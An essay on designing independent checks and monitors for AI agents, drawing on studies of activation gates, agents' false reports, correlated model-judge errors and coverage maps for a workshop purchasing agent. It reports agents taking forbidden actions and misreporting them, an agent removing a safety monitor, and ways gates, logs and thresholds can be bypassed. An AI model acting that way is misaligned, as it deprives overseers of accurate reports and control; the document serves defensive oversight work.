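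The standard Seaquest instructions explained how to write checks but did not mention that the program would run unattended. The researchers added a paragraph saying that nobody would watch the program and that the agent would be called back only if an assumption broke. In new Codex programs written with this paragraph, misses fell from 69% to 6%. All 16 new programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the 16 standard programs did. Without these checks, the new programs would have missed 70%. False alarms rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged games.

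An AppWorld program can't observe whether its report is correct, so it can't use a progress check. A similar paragraph cut Codex's misses there from 95% to 0%, with no false alarms on unchanged days. The researchers had predicted that Codex would still miss at least half of the failures. Codex wrote checks that get the same information in independent ways and compare the results. For example, the program requests a filtered list, then filters the full list itself and compares the two. Like SilentGuard's count identity, such a comparison would still pass if a service gave wrong but consistent answers.

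The paragraph did not work for every model. The table gives the share of AppWorld failures that the programs' own checks missed.

| Author model | Standard instructions | With the purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

Mistral's 51% is misleading because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed.

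When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed nothing, but they also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged games. Codex did best when the researchers told it which outcome the checks had to protect.

### What internal activations add

A model's activations are also evidence that most checks do not use. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a readout to flag unauthorised actions from these activations. The readout can do no better than chance until the agent has read the fact that determines whether the action is allowed. Its AUROC is only 0.58 immediately after the agent reads that fact, but rises to 0.94 once the agent has finished its reasoning and is about to write the tool call.

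By then, however, the plan also appears in the text. The researchers gave the same cases to a classifier trained on the text and to a language model that read the agent's reasoning.

| Unauthorised actions compared with | Activations | Text classifier | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other cases | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Different actions | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| The same action when authorised | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

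Activations did best at distinguishing an unauthorised action from different actions. Text did better when the action was the same and only the permission differed, because the text included the permission. The readout's main advantage at this stage is speed, since a gate based on it takes less than a tenth of a second per action, while the language model took 33 seconds.

The researchers used the readout to control four open-weight agents. At the first flag in a run, the harness discarded the proposed action and had the model rewrite that turn with a correction added to its activations to favour compliant behaviour. At any later flag, the harness asked an approver before running the action. The tests started just before a point where the agent had previously committed a violation, so violations were common without the gate.

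| Model | Runs with a violation, without the gate | With the gate | Authorised work completed, without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

The gate has to examine every action. When it intervened only once, 70% of the violations it had prevented on Gemma-4 happened within the next six turns. The approver in these tests was a simulated person who knew the right answer, so its decisions brought in evidence from outside the agent. But correcting the activations at every flag, with no approver, reduced violations by similar amounts. The approver mainly kept false alarms from blocking legitimate work.

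The gate also depends on the agent understanding that the action is forbidden. Fayyazi and colleagues tested the gate with gpt-oss on simulated airline bookings, where the agent mostly broke rules it had not checked. The gate made no real difference, with violations in 15.0% of runs with it and 14.2% without it. In related tests, the agent had never looked up the reservation in two-thirds of its forbidden cancellations. A rule that blocks a cancellation until the agent has read the reservation would address this more directly than a better readout.

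### False accounts of violations

An agent's final report is often the only record its user reads. In Fayyazi and colleagues' main tests, Gemma-4 took an action after reading that it was forbidden in 13% of runs, and the other three models did so in 2% to 5%. The share of reports that then misrepresented what had happened was 5% for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse. A language model judged each report by comparing it with the environment's log, and in blind checks about 90% of the reports it marked as false were false.

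In one run of the cloud bill task, Muse stopped a cluster that another team had reserved. It then asked for permission as if the cluster were still running, and the owner refused. In its final report, Muse said it had not been allowed to stop the cluster. The log contained the command, its success and the later request, so checking the order of events would have exposed the false report.

Across 1,081 violations by three of the models, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after the violation, compared with 8% when it had not. Differences between the models explain part of this gap, because Muse asked late far more often than the others and misreported about 70% of its violations either way. Within the same model and task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request. But late requests were rare, and a rule that looks only for them would miss roughly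 half of the false reports. Comparing every report with the log could catch those too.

The agent does not reliably make that comparison itself. Inserting an accurate log of its actions before the report reduced the rate of false reports after a late request only from 80% to 71%. Preventing the violation with the gate and the approver worked better, reducing the share of runs that ended in a misreported violation from 9.6% to 1.1% across three models.

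### Can a reader of the text tell knowledge from invention?

These results suggest that an agent's text often contains usable evidence. But in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications, regardless of the model's size or training.

One proof concerns a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. An honest model would report the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. The model receives only the question, so it gives each response with the same probability in both cases. If honesty requires the right response at least 90% of the time in each case, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and also decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible.

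The arithmetic is correct, but the proof assumes that the same model exists in both worlds. If the study is real, the model may have read it during training, and its answers would differ. The proof therefore applies only when training gave the model no information about which world it is in. It also concerns what the model can know, not what a reader can detect from its answer.

The other proof concerns the supervisor. It assumes that verifying a certain fabrication takes more resources than the supervisor has, so the supervisor observes the same thing whether the answer is true or invented. No reward based on that observation can teach the model to answer in the first case and decline in the second. This follows, but only for fabrications that the supervisor cannot recognise and lacks the resources to look up. In an accompanying computer-checked model, the judge accepts every answer outside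 a set of obvious lies, so it accepts plausible lies by definition. Mason and Anand acknowledge that the formal results depend on such definitions.

The paper's own measurements show that text does carry some information. Four models with four to eight billion parameters answered 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the other half had none, such as questions about invented people. Answer length separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, and combinations of text features reached up to 0.70.

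The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, which means they tended to be more confident when they were making things up. Mason and Anand present this as a failure of self-reports, but a supervisor who knew about the pattern could reverse the score and get 0.64 to 0.72.

The proposed alternative is entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. Its AUROC was 0.757, a modest improvement on text. In a test where the supervisor could verify 30% of the answers, choosing which to verify by length raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%. These figures probably overstate how well either signal detects false answers, because the AUROCs measure how well each separates questions with an answer from questions without one. A supervisor could recognise some of the unanswerable questions, such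 as those about the future, without reading the answer.

Entropy also gave the wrong signal for citations, because the models produced invented references with more certainty than real ones. For citations, Mason and Anand checked whether the source existed, which raised accuracy to 91.8%. The supervisor still read only the text but compared it with an outside record.

The claim is defensible only in a narrower form. If a model would write exactly the same answer with or without the relevant information, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it was made up. How often this happens has to be measured, both for answers and for failures in an agent's log.

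### The same-records test

When an operator learns of a missed failure from another source, such as a customer's complaint, giving the monitor's records to an outsider can show whether they contained a trace of it:

1. Collect exactly what the monitor had when it should have raised an alarm. Remove anything that arrived later, such as the complaint.
2. Mix the records of several failures with those of sound runs, including some unusual ones, and remove all labels.
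3. Give them to a person or model that did not write the checks. Ask which runs failed and what in the records shows it.
4. Compare the answers with what actually happened, counting false alarms as well as misses.

The test can work with only a few failed runs. Suppose the outsider receives eight logs and knows that four of the runs failed. The chance of sorting all eight correctly by guessing is 1 in 70.

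Cao and colleagues had Codex judge recordings of its own programs, eight at a time and without labels. In Seaquest, it recognised that the environment had changed in all 120 recordings of failures and reported no change in the 80 recordings where the environment was unchanged. It judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failures and in 9% of the games with a harmless change. In AppWorld, it recognised all 24 failing days and raised no false alarm on 16 normal ones. The records therefore contained enough evidence to detect most of the failures, even though the programs' checks had missed most such failures.

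Finding a failure this way is easier than catching it live, because the judge can compare good and bad runs. The operator should therefore turn the clue into a rule and test it on new runs before relying on it. For the surplus filters, the clue would be a pack size of 10 beside an order for 40.

A failure may have left a trace even if the outsider finds nothing. On failing AppWorld days, Codex found the change every time, but Qwen3.8-27B recognised it 62% of the time, Mistral-Medium-3.5 50% and gemma-4-31B only 10%. An operator who had asked only gemma-4-31B would have wrongly concluded that most of these failures were unobservable.

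After a negative result, the operator can use a more capable judge and then try to describe a sound run that would have produced the same records. If such a run is possible, as it is for the supplier's outdated stock figure, the evidence has to come from another source.

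## Which checks must be external and what makes them independent

If a sound run could have produced the same records as a failed one, no check on those records can tell the two apart. So when a failure could leave all of the system's own evidence unchanged, at least one check for it must be external, using evidence from outside the system.

A check is not independent if the agent can rewrite the evidence it relies on. When the purchasing agent falsely marks late requests as delivered, the log records the changes. But if the agent can also edit the log, it can delete those entries, leaving the manager with the same records as after a week when every request was delivered on time.

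The rule requires outside checks for some failures but not all. For each class of failure, the table shows when the system's own evidence can be enough and what outside evidence an operator needs otherwise.

| Failure | The system's own evidence can be enough if | Outside evidence needed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool result | The service's replies contradict each other | A count of the shelf, or a source that does not draw on the same database |
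| False claim in a message | The user's instructions already rule out the action | Confirmation from the person named, by a route the sender does not control |
| Altered measurement | A log that the agent cannot edit contains the change | A new measurement on data the agent cannot reach |
| Real system described as a test | Tool replies clearly identify the real system | The actual network settings and a list of permitted targets, from the people responsible for them |
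| Side effect | The agent requested the change and the log contains the request | A separate comparison of the end state before and after, and reports from the people affected |
| Action missing from the log | The surviving entries have a gap in their numbering | The receiver's own record of what arrived |
| Fault in a chip or in the serving software | The output has a visible defect, such as stray characters | The same calculation on a chip of a different design, or a test with a known answer |
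| Stopped monitor | Never, because a stopped program cannot report that it has stopped | A receiver on another machine that notices a missing heartbeat |
| Evidence that no check uses | Always | None, only a new rule |

### Checking the final result

Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why guarding every step between the mechanic's request and the delivery would still leave gaps. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and the second computer reassembles the file and writes it to its disk. A disk, a program, a processor or the network can damage the file on the way, and a perfect network would remove only one of these threats.

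They recommend a check that covers the whole path. The second computer reads the finished copy back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole content) and sends it to the first computer. If it matches the checksum of the original, the first computer treats the transfer as complete. Otherwise, it starts again.

A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the computers that link local networks, so programmers assumed the whole route was reliable. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million it copied inside its own memory. Parts of an operating system's source code passed through it repeatedly, and the owners of the damaged files had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

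Confirmations have the same weakness. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a confirmation to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the target computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the target had acted on the message. A success code from the workshop's database likewise confirms that the agent has written an order, but not that anyone has packed the filters.

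In the workshop, an end-to-end check means counting the filters on delivery and comparing the count with what the mechanic wanted. This catches an outdated stock record, a misread email and a surplus caused by the pack size, even if nobody predicted those errors. But it comes late, since it has to wait for delivery, and it would not catch the cut to a colleague's brake pads, which belong to a different order.

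Checks along the way are therefore still worth having. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in 100. A file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, so a program that checks only the finished file must often send all of it again. Resending only the lost messages avoids most of that work. An agent's own checks similarly catch many errors early and with little effort, leaving fewer for the storekeeper to find.

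### Four kinds of independence

A check can be independent of an agent in four ways. It has independent evidence if its information does not pass through the agent. It has independent causes of failure if whatever makes the agent go wrong does not also make the check fail. It has independent control if the agent cannot alter or silence it, and independent authority if it can stop an action without the agent's cooperation. A check that has any three of these can still fail because it lacks the fourth.

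The gateways lacked independent evidence because the faulty gateway supplied both the damaged packet and a checksum that matched the damage. The next gateway on the route could reject a packet whose checksum was wrong, but it had no reason to reject this one, even though it was a separate, working machine that the faulty gateway could not reprogram.

Suppose the workshop installs a program at its loading bay that reads the supplier's delivery notes and can refuse a delivery. The agent has no access to this program. A note lists "40 × F-20, pack of 10", and the program accepts it as 40 filters rather than 400, because it runs on the same language model as the agent and makes the same mistake about packs. The program has its own evidence, but the shared model can make both fail for the same reason.

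The workshop replaces the model with a simple rule that multiplies the two numbers and refuses any delivery more than 10% above the request. The rule reads the 10% limit from a settings table in the workshop's database that the agent can edit. While tidying up the table, the agent changes the limit to 1,000%, and the rule accepts the next delivery of 400 filters. The check now fails because it lacks independent control. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor during a routine task shows that this can happen without an attacker.

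Finally, suppose a storekeeper counts the supplier's shelf every afternoon and finds it empty. The storekeeper's evidence and judgement are independent, and the agent cannot interfere. The check works, but the storekeeper has no authority to hold the order and can only email the manager, who reads the message the next morning, after the supplier has collected the order.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two checks that have the authority to act. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

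Both designs rely on a safe state that the check can bring about. The workshop has one too, since it can hold an order until a person reviews it. But false alarms do more harm when a check has the authority to act. A check that wrongly flags 20% of sound orders is a nuisance if it only sends emails, but a serious obstacle if it stops every order it flags.

### What a shared cause does to two checks

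If two checks each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, 1% of failures will get past both.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a misunderstanding about pack sizes. This cause accounts for 3% of all failures, and both checks miss every one of them. Each check misses another 7% for reasons of its own, and these coincide in 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%, of cases:

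0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

Together, the two checks miss 35 out of every 1,000 failures (3.5%), whereas multiplying their individual miss rates gives only 10.

A third check with the same weakness hardly helps. It reduces the combined miss rate to 0.03 + 0.07³, or 3.03%, and adding more such checks can't bring it below 3%. Halving the shared part would do more: if only 15% of each check's misses had a common cause, two checks would together miss 0.015 + 0.085², or 2.2%.

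### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Engineers had long hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, as this method assumes. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had passed 200 acceptance tests.

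In a million further tests, every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

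The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting the experiment. The original paper limits the result to one small application and does not conclude that the method is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents built on different models produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

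Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests, which accounts for 218 of the 387. The shared mistakes mostly survived the vote, and the groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures. Voting therefore protects well against one program that fails badly on its own, but poorly against a misunderstanding that many of them share.

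*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

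Different models also often make the same errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This affects monitoring because a model that grades another accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. In these tests, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves.

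*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as ability rose.

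More recent models show the same trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two models err on exactly the same cases. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

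A correlation can be converted into a joint miss rate. If two checks each miss a share p of failures and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For p = 10% and ρ = 0.56, this is 1% + 5%, or 6%. The earlier example, which assumed that 30% of misses had a common cause, would then be too optimistic. But choosing between two responses is a different task from catching an agent's failures, so an operator should treat 0.56 as a warning and measure the correlation for the checks in use.

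The same correlation limits what a panel of models can add. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges made from five smaller models with two prompts each. The judges' average correlation was 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models.

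*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided the equivalent of about two independent votes. On one dataset, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be on debatable questions. That does not affect the practical result that the best single judge did about as well as the panel, or better, on each dataset.

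In tests by Hossain and colleagues, choosing models from different companies did little to make them more independent. Leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 within one company. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. A leading model and a smaller one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five smaller judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent votes do not guarantee a better decision if the added voters are often wrong. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% on their own.

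A different model may still be a useful second reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by one model. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak, because Song had to exclude one run of doubtful origin and could not verify the remaining records of the original model's reviews.

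In all these experiments, the models or programs worked from the same input. Changing the model can make the causes of failure more independent, but it does not change the evidence.

### Units that test one another

If no check is fully reliable, several agents could test one another. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) calculated how many units this takes, assuming that a sound unit always tests others correctly and a faulty one may report any result. If up to t units may be faulty, identifying all of them from one round of tests requires at least 2t + 1 units.

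Four units that check each other are too few to identify two faulty ones. Suppose A and B are faulty while C and D are sound. C and D approve each other and reject A and B, but A and B may also approve each other and reject C and D. The verdicts could be exactly the same if C and D were the faulty pair, so nobody can tell from the verdicts alone which pair to trust.

If at most two of five units are faulty, at least three are sound. When every unit tests every other, those three pass one another's tests. If each unit in a ring passes the test run by the unit before it, either all of them are sound or all are faulty, because a faulty unit would have failed a test run by a sound one. A ring of three cannot be entirely faulty, so its members are sound and their test results for the other two units are correct. Having every unit test every other takes 20 tests, but with a suitable arrangement,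 two tests of each unit are enough, or ten in all.

The limit t is an assumption that the tests cannot confirm. If three of five agents share a misunderstanding, they may approve one another and reject the two that are right. Given the measurements of shared errors, this is a realistic danger for language models. The other assumption, that a sound unit never misses a fault, is also optimistic for AI reviewers.

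One trusted outside source can settle a disagreement between agents without a majority. If two agents conclude that the filters are in stock and two conclude that they are not, someone can settle the matter by looking at the shelf.

### A gate and repeated attempts

A gate combines control with authority. Its strength depends on how it handles an agent that tries again.

Suppose a gate examines each order separately and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. An agent that receives a refusal often changes the order and resubmits it. The chance that the gate refuses ten different unsafe orders in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that it admits at least one. After 50 tries, that chance is 92%. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* points out that this can happen without any harmful intent, as long as the agent keeps trying different orders.

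These figures assume that the gate's errors on different proposals are independent. If it gives all variants the same verdict, ten tries are no riskier than one. In the worst case, its errors never coincide, and the chances add up to 50% for ten tries. An operator can allow for this by limiting the agent to ten tries and making the gate strict enough to admit only 0.5% of unsafe orders. This keeps the total chance of admitting an unsafe order at or below 5%, but the gate will usually reject more sound orders too.

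The paper's solution is to certify a whole set of actions. The gate decides which actions to permit using its own evidence, without relying on the agent's proposal. The operator controls the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If that probability is 5%, an agent can submit a thousand unsafe orders and the chance that the gate permits any of them is still at most 5%, because it always refuses actions outside the set. The paper proves that a guarantee for every possible agent, including one that knows exactly where the gate is wrong, requires controlling this probability.

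For the mechanic's request, the set of permitted orders might contain orders for up to 40 units of part F-20 at no more than $6 each. An agent that tried to order 400 filters would be refused however it worded its justification. If a language model instead judged whether each order seemed reasonable, one of the wordings might eventually get the order approved.

Certifying a set limits the risk of each decision, but not the total risk over time. If the gate produces a new set every working day and each has a 0.1% chance of containing an unsafe order, the total risk over 250 days can reach 25%.

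The guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to bypass the gate. If the agent has a password for the supplier's website, it can order there directly. If a rule skips the check when the agent reports high confidence, the agent can avoid the check by reporting high confidence. The agent's suggestions are harmless if they can only remove actions from the permitted set.

Certifying a set does not replace outside evidence, since a gate that relies on the supplier's outdated stock figure will still permit the order.

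### Errors, costs, privacy and who checks the checker

Outside checks also have blind spots. A storekeeper can miscount, and a count on delivery does not cover the colleague's brake pads. But an outside check can be useful without being better than the agent's own checks. If the agent's checks miss 10% of failures and the storekeeper misses 20% for unrelated reasons, together they miss 2%. If the agent instead added a second internal check with a 10% miss rate and the shared weakness described above, together the internal checks would miss 3.5%. This comparison applies only to failures that the internal checks can detect. They cannot detect the empty shelf, so the storekeeper is the only protection against it.

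Cost used to be the main obstacle to redundant software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. This mostly makes it cheaper to add reviews of the same evidence, which have the fastest-diminishing returns. A call to the warehouse may be a better use of money than another model's review, even if it costs more, because it provides new evidence.

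An operator does not have to check everything. Suppose one stock figure in 200 is wrong, a call that reveals the error costs $2, and a failed order usually costs $300. The expected loss without a call is $1.50, so the call is not worthwhile. If a customer needs the van the next morning and a failure would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $5, so the call is worthwhile. Occasional checks on routine orders can show whether the error rate is still one in 200.

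Privacy limits who can perform a check, but many checks need very little data. In the file transfer described by Saltzer and colleagues, the second computer returns only a checksum of the file. The workshop's supplier can confirm the highest order number it has received without access to the mechanics' emails. However, a checksum can sometimes reveal the content it was calculated from. If a message contains only a quantity between 1 and 500, anyone can calculate all 500 checksums and find the match, so the two sides need to include a secret key in the calculation. Some reviews, such as judging whether an agent understood a customer's complaint, require private material. For these, a reviewer inside the company who has no role in running the agent may be a better choice than an outside firm.

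If every checker must itself be checked, the chain of checks never ends. Having units check each other does not solve the problem, because mutual testing works only if the number of faulty units stays below a limit that the tests cannot establish.

Testing cannot rule out that two checks will both miss the same failure. If two checks together catch all of 300 planted failures, the operator can be 95% confident only that their joint miss rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million planted failures. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent where the required failure rates are extremely low.

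In practice, the chain of checks can end at one that people can examine completely. A rule that compares an order with a limit may be ten lines of code, which a programmer can read and test at every boundary. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* recommends this kind of fixed calculation for the gate, so that only the estimate of the facts is subject to chance. For the facts, the chain ends at something like a person counting filters on a shelf. That person can miscount, but an error in the supplier's database won't affect the count, and a second count takes only a few minutes. Another layer is worth adding only if the losses it is likely to prevent exceed its cost.

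## How to map the gaps in a deployment

Outside checks cost money and staff time, so an operator has to decide where to put them. A coverage map, the table of possible failures against observation channels, gives a basis for that decision. Drawing one up takes seven steps:

1. List the observation channels, with who writes each one, who can alter it and what it leaves out.
2. List the harmful outcomes, including those that have never happened.
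3. For each outcome and each channel, ask whether the channel would read differently if the harm had occurred and everything else had stayed the same.
4. Mark each outcome as observable (a check looks for the difference), unexamined (no check does) or unobservable (no channel would differ).
5. Write a new rule for each unexamined outcome. Give each unobservable one an outside check or a safe default, or record that the business accepts the risk.
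6. Plant faults to test the map.
7. Redo the map when tools or permissions change.

### The channels

The workshop's purchasing agent has five channels. The harness's log also contains copies of the replies, so its row here covers only the agent's requests.

| Channel | Who writes it | Who can alter it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock replies | The supplier's server | The supplier, or an intruder on its server or on a relay | The shelf itself |
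| Purchasing inbox | Mechanics, the supplier and anyone who knows the address | Anyone who controls a sender's account | Agreements by phone or in person |
| Database replies | The workshop's database | The database's administrators | Later changes by staff or automatic rules |
| Requests in the log | The harness | Anyone with write access to the log file, which the agent lacks | Calls that bypass the harness or that it repeats by itself |
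| Daily report | The agent | The agent | Whatever the agent does not mention |

The second and third columns can be harder to fill in than they look. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber security agencies from Australia's allies, describes a fictional company whose procurement agent has broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every entry records the trusted agent's identity but not who was directing it.

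The last column is the hardest to fill in. Operators can ask programmers which calls the harness repeats, but they may not know of every route around the harness. Under strict conditions, operators can estimate how many actions are missing by comparing the log with other records.

### Two ways to list harmful outcomes

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through a system part by part and considers how each part can fail and what would follow. In the workshop, the team would soon find that the stock service can return the wrong total, the harness can repeat a write, and the monitoring program can crash.

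This method can also estimate a test's coverage, the share of failures it would reveal. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide to the safety standard IEC 61508, lists the ways in which a shutdown valve fails and identifies which of them a routine test would reveal. Failure to close accounts for 32% of failures, structural defects for 24%, slow operation for 11%, internal leaks for 15% and other causes for 18%. The guide counts all of these except internal leaks as revealed by the test, so it puts coverage at 85%. But that figure rests on an assumption that a visual inspection would reveal the "other" failures. If it revealed none of them, coverage would be 67%.

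Checking a deployment part by part can miss harm that comes from how the parts combine, even when each one works as its designers intended. When the agent cuts a colleague's order for brake pads, the budget rule works, the database accepts a permitted change, and the agent places the order that the mechanic requested.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses that matter, such as a van that is not ready or money spent on unwanted parts. The analyst then draws a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks when it could lead to a loss:

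- Nobody gives it: the agent reports an order that it never placed.
- Somebody gives it when they should not: the agent changes a colleague's order.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence: the order reaches the database after the supplier's evening collection.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long: the harness keeps sending a write that has already succeeded.

The feedback lines in this diagram are observation channels, so an analyst who finishes the diagram has done much of the first step in mapping the gaps.

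ASD recommends STPA for agents and calls traditional analysis of separate components insufficient, because risks often emerge from interactions. Its argument is plausible, but the guidance gives no figures for how many hazards each method finds. STPA also doesn't produce failure rates, which an operator needs to decide how often to audit. A small business could reasonably begin with the losses and instructions, then examine each component to find causes and estimate how often they occur.

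### The completed map

The table shows which channels would reveal each outcome by 5.30 pm, half an hour before the supplier collects the orders. Evidence that arrives after 5.30 pm would be too late to stop the orders.

| Outcome | Stock replies | Inbox | Database replies | Requests in the log | Daily report | Mark | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is empty, but the supplier's record lists 120 filters | No | No | No | No | No | Unobservable | Call the warehouse about urgent orders; accept the risk on routine ones |
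| 400 filters arrive because each pack holds ten | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unexamined | Multiply each order by the pack size |
| The agent misreads 40 as 400 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observable | Keep the alarm for orders above 500 units |
| An intruder requests parts from a mechanic's email account | No | No | No | No | No | Unobservable | Hold orders above $500 until the manager has phoned the mechanic |
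| The agent cuts a colleague's order | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unexamined | Remove the agent's permission to edit other people's orders |
| The harness writes one order twice | No | No | No | No | No | Unobservable | Compare the database itself with the log at 5.30 pm |
| The agent reports an order it never placed | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unexamined | Compare the report with the log |
| The agent alters live orders that it takes for test data | No | No | No | No | No | Unobservable | Give it credentials that open only the test copy |
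| The monitoring program stops | No | No | No | No | No | Unobservable | Use a heartbeat receiver on another machine |

To justify each "no", the manager should be able to describe an ordinary day on which the channel would contain the same thing as it does during the failure. For example, when the harness writes an order twice, the first reply gets lost and the second arrives normally, so the log has one request and one reply, as it would after a single write. A common reason for writing "yes" without checking is that "the log records everything", but asking which field would differ usually shows whether the "yes" is correct.

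A "yes" means that the evidence would differ, but a check may need a second channel to recognise the difference. For example, an order for 400 filters could be correct, and it looks suspicious only when the quantity requested by email was 40. A rule based only on the log has to rely on a crude limit on order size.

The five unobservable outcomes need different responses. A call to the warehouse is worth making only for urgent orders, so the manager can accept the risk for routine ones and write down why. Where the risk is an intruder, the safe default is to hold the order, which rarely does much harm. Giving the test copy separate credentials prevents the harm rather than detecting it, provided the agent uses only those credentials for test work.

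The manager also has to confirm that each outside check has all four kinds of independence, from the source of the evidence to the power to stop an order. The 5.30 pm comparison fails if it gets the list of orders from the harness. It has to read the database under its own account, and someone must be able to hold the orders before 6 pm.

### Which gaps to close first

A map of a larger deployment may contain hundreds of gaps. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three factors to decide how much failure detection an agent needs: stakes (how serious the consequences could be), reversibility (how easily someone can undo an action), and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do).

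Reach describes the agent as a whole, so it mainly affects how long the list of outcomes should be. The workshop's agent has three fixed tools, but an agent that chooses and combines its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can spread an error further, and its operator will need checks at more points. Stakes and reversibility help rank the outcomes on the list.

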